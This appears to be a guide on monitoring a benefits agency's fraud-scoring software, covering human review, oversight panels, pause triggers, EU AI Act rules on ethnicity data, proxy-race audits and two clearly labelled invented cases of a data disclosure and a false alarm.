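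Staff also need the authority and the time to disagree with the system. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Spain, police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. The tool may often have been right, so that figure alone does not prove that officers deferred to it.

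Loyalty to an employer can also lead to unfair decisions. In the European Commission's Joint Research Centre's experiments on hiring and lending, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The payroll fault also shows that investigators can correct every wrong flag they see without noticing a pattern. Investigators at the benefits agency clear nine in ten of the flagged people with two jobs, so they are not deferring to the software about this group. But an investigator who handles 400 flags a year sees only about 48 from the group, or fewer than one a week. The agency also stops the payment before she opens the file, so her review cannot prevent the harm.

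The agency therefore asks its investigators every week what looked wrong, and it sets no targets for confirmed fraud. To measure how much investigators defer to the system, it gives 200 flagged claims a year to a second investigator, whose copy omits the score, any sign of the flag and the first investigator's decision. The EDPS notes that such parallel review encourages independent thinking, whereas a reviewer who checks a colleague's finished decision may be influenced by it.

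### Who examines the signals

The fraud team knows the system best but has the most to lose if violations are found. An outside regulator is more independent but lacks daily access. The agency compromises by creating a monitoring unit that reports to its chief lawyer instead of the fraud director. It also appoints an outside panel made up of a welfare adviser, a lawyer and a statistician. The panel can see every record, open an inquiry and publish its findings. Members serve a single three-year term, which makes them less likely to grow too close to the agency, although the panel loses their experience when they leave.

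Independent reviewers can make the same mistake as the agency they review. The highest Dutch court, for example, accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* warns that a check fails unnoticed if the software, the reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way. The lawyer on the panel therefore works from the statute and recent rulings without first reading the agency's manual.

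### When to act

The agency sets its triggers and deadlines before any signal arrives. A "pause" means halting a suspect practice during the inquiry, usually by paying flagged claimants until an investigator has finished.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Three unrelated reports of the same problem; a monthly flag count for a group that chance would produce less than once in 50 times; a file that neither reader could defend; or a written legal objection | Start within 5 working days and report within 20 | Anyone in the unit or on the panel |
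| Pause | A large enough chance of a real fault; or a ruling or written legal advice that the practice is unlawful | 2 working days | Head of the unit |
| Correction | A cause confirmed in files that the unit did not use to find it | Contact and repay everyone affected within 20 working days; fix the cause within 30 | The agency's director |

The pause starts automatically if a deadline passes without a written decision. Human Services kept averaging incomes for more than two years after a tribunal ruled against it, partly because no one had to decide to continue.

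How large a chance of a fault justifies a pause depends on what each mistake would cost. The agency should pause when

$$p \times H > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the fault is real, $H$ is the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and $C$ is the cost of the pause. If the payroll fault is real, it wrongly stops 90 payments a month. If each stop costs a household €50 in borrowing and late fees, $H$ is €4,500. During the pause, the agency would also pay about 10 claimants €300 each that they were not due. If it never recovers half of that, $C$ is €1,500. The agency should therefore pause if the probability is above one in three.

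The €50 figure leaves out distress and the risk of eviction, and counting them would lower the threshold. The formula does not apply once a lawyer has advised that a practice is unlawful, because an agency may not weigh savings against its duty to obey the law.

### Data that people have reason to withhold

A benefits agency can't tell whether its software discriminates by ethnicity without some information about claimants' ethnicity. But a claimant may reasonably not want the agency to have that information, because the Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality to help choose whom to check.

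Article 4a of the EU AI Act would let the agency use such data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The agency would have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work and record why it needed the real data. It would also have to pseudonymise the data, control and document who sees them, keep them from other parties, and delete them afterwards.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission originally proposed that the use need only be "necessary", and the Council and Parliament raised the standard to strict necessity. Europe's data protection authorities had also called for strict necessity that January, according to the National Law Review. The rule protects claimants, but it makes long-term monitoring awkward because the agency can keep only totals to compare with next year's. It also covers only AI systems,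 so a deployer with a simple points formula like DUO's probably could not rely on it.

One alternative is to guess people's ethnicity from other data. American regulators and lenders often estimate race from a person's name and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their own race. They compared average monthly car insurance prices for each group with those for white voters.

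| Group | Extra cost, using stated race | Extra cost, using estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |

The method labelled about a third of Black voters as white. Wrong labels mix the groups, which by itself would have reduced the measured gap for Black voters to $1.71. The gap came out too large instead, probably because the method tends to assign people to the largest group in their neighbourhood, and prices also vary by neighbourhood. The prices in this test were averages for each postal area, so the distortion may be smaller where prices depend less on location.

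*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a fair result for the estimated groups does not guarantee a fair result for the real ones. Suppose a minority makes up 40% of claimants in one district and 80% in another, and the method labels everyone in the first district as majority and everyone in the second as minority. If the software flags 10% of claimants in each district, the labels show no disparity, even if the software flags minority claimants twice as often as majority claimants within each district.

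The other alternative is to use a trusted third party. In the DUO case, the early findings relied on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine, until Statistics Netherlands matched DUO's records with its own data on origin. This avoids most of the errors of guessing people's origin and keeps the sensitive data away from the agency. But Holstege and colleagues report that Statistics Netherlands does not publish results for groups of fewer than 10 people, and that having only totals prevented them from analysing precisely how origin, clusters and risk ratings were related. An official category such as a parent's country of birth may also differ from how people describe themselves.

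*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that such access is often hard to get, and instead combines separate datasets to estimate a range of possible values. That range can be very wide. If the software flags 8% of claimants in a district where 40% of claimants belong to a minority, the flag rate for the minority could be anything from 0% to 20%.

The agency decides to ask the national statistics office for a match once a year. It would consider holding sensitive data itself only if the totals showed a disparity it could not explain. It would also struggle to show that holding the data was strictly necessary if the totals were enough. A lawyer must still approve the transfer to the office, because records of disability benefits are themselves health data.

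### Publishing results and revising the assessment

Twice a year the agency publishes the number of claims, flags, stops and successful appeals for each group, so that readers can calculate their own ratios. It withholds counts small enough to identify someone and details that would help fraudsters. It also lists every inquiry with its dates and outcome, including false alarms. The agency publishes an inquiry when it closes, or after 60 days if it is still open. Publishing each signal immediately would be more open, but could spread an accusation that a review of the files later disproves.

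Every closed inquiry leads to a change in the impact assessment. A new kind of harm becomes a listed risk, with a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. An unexpected group of victims is added to the monthly comparison. If the cause was a change in procedure, the assessment records which safeguard was lost, and nobody may move it again without the unit's agreement. If someone had warned the agency, the assessment records the warning and why officials set it aside. A false alarm also gets a short entry, so that the next analyst can recognise a similar one.

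EFF recommends a similar cycle, in which data from complaints and court challenges feed into repeated human rights assessments. Each assessment ends with the question of whether the government should keep using the system at all, which the agency has to answer every year. Most monitoring reports omit this question.

Published guidance supports the general design better than the details.

| Design choice | Guidance | Support |
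|---|---|---|
| Compare results between groups | EFF asks for figures by gender, ethnicity, age, disability and income, among others | Strong: such comparisons exposed disparities in Sweden, Barcelona and the Netherlands |
| Separate monitors from the programme | EFF asks for independent oversight | Good: the experiments with 1,400 professionals, and Robodebt |
| Hide the score from a second reviewer | The EDPS recommends considering it | Moderate: experiments on deference, mostly in medicine |
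| Plant test cases | The EDPS describes it | Limited: borrowed from airport security |
| Read files without a checklist | Neither prescribes it | Judgment |
| Numbers for triggers and deadlines | Neither gives any | Judgment |

### An invented signal

In this invented case, the software has been running since January 2028. The payroll fault would be an easy test for monitoring, because it shows up in the log within about a week. A harder test is the disclosure of disability benefits to employers, which no group comparison would show.

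| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 September | Managers tell investigators to close files within ten days. The unit adds this to its list of changes but sees no risk. Some investigators start phoning employers instead of waiting for payslips. |
| 16 October | A claimant uses the link in her letter to report that her manager has asked about her illness, which she had never mentioned at work. |
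| 24 October | A lawyer reading a random file finds the note "phoned employer to confirm hours" and asks what the employer learned. |
| 30 October | An advice centre passes on two similar reports. That makes three, so the unit opens an inquiry. |
| 1 November | Two claimants confirm what happened. The head of the unit stops all calls to employers. |
| 3 November | The agency reports a data breach to the data protection authority, within the 72 hours that the GDPR allows. |
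| 20 November | The lawyer advises that investigators revealed health information without legal authority. |
| 4 December | The agency writes to everyone who may be affected, explains how to claim compensation, and requires written consent for any future call. |
| 11 December | The agency publishes its revised impact assessment and sends it to the market surveillance authority. |

To estimate the scale, the unit reads a random sample of 60 files from the 480 claims flagged since 4 September in which the claimant has a job and receives a disability benefit. It finds a note of a call in 24 of them, which suggests about 190 calls in total, or between 130 and 250. Investigators admit in private interviews that they did not record every call, so the agency writes to all 480 claimants.

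The pause is an easy decision because investigators can ask claimants for payslips instead. It is much harder to find a remedy, since sending employers a letter doesn't undo the disclosure of what they have already learned.

The agency's standard figures improved throughout. After the September instruction, the average length of a stop fell from ten days to eight, and flag rates did not change for any group. A manager who looked only at these figures would have concluded that the investigators were doing well.

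The revised assessment now describes how investigators confirm a claimant's hours. It lists employees whose benefit reveals an illness among the people affected, and disclosure to employers among the risks. The agency also forecasts that no employer will learn of a benefit from agency staff, and adds a question about this to its yearly calls to 300 claimants. If none of them reports a disclosure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

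When managers change a rule, the unit now also asks three or four investigators how they will comply in practice. If it had asked on 4 September, somebody would probably have mentioned the phone.

An inquiry after a single report would have stopped the calls two weeks earlier and spared about 45 people, but the agency receives thousands of reports a year and can't open an inquiry into each.

### An invented false alarm

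On 5 February 2029 the monthly comparison shows 18 flags for claimants aged 60 to 64 in one district, where 10 were expected. Chance would produce 18 or more only about 1.4% of the time, so the unit opens an inquiry. Its head, who remembers the phone calls, also pauses payment stops for the group.

Two readers go through all 18 files, which takes seven staff days, and an analyst and a lawyer spend another five. They find nothing wrong with the software. In 13 of the files the income really was incorrect, mostly because a factory had closed in December and people had misreported their final wages. During the pause, the agency overpaid these 13 households by €300 each. It now has to recover the money from people who have just lost their jobs, so the false alarm has harmed claimants too.

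The head of the unit had misjudged the odds. The agency compares 200 groups a month. If they were all this size, about three would reach the trigger by chance each month. If real faults cause one alarm every two months, only about one alarm in seven is real, well below the one in three that would justify a pause.

About 34 false alarms a year, at 12 staff days each, would take more than 400 staff days, over two-fifths of the staff time needed for all five sources of evidence. The agency could raise the trigger from 18 flags to 22 to reduce false alarms to fewer than two a year. But a real fault that raised the group's average from 10 flags a month to 18 would then take about five months to detect instead of two.

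The agency keeps the trigger at 18 and adds a quicker first step. One reader spends a day on five randomly chosen files, and the unit opens a full inquiry only if at least two contain the same unexplained mistake. If a fault had caused the eight extra flags, the sample would include at least two of those eight files about 77% of the time. If the reader misses a fault, it will probably push the number of flags to the trigger again within a couple of months.
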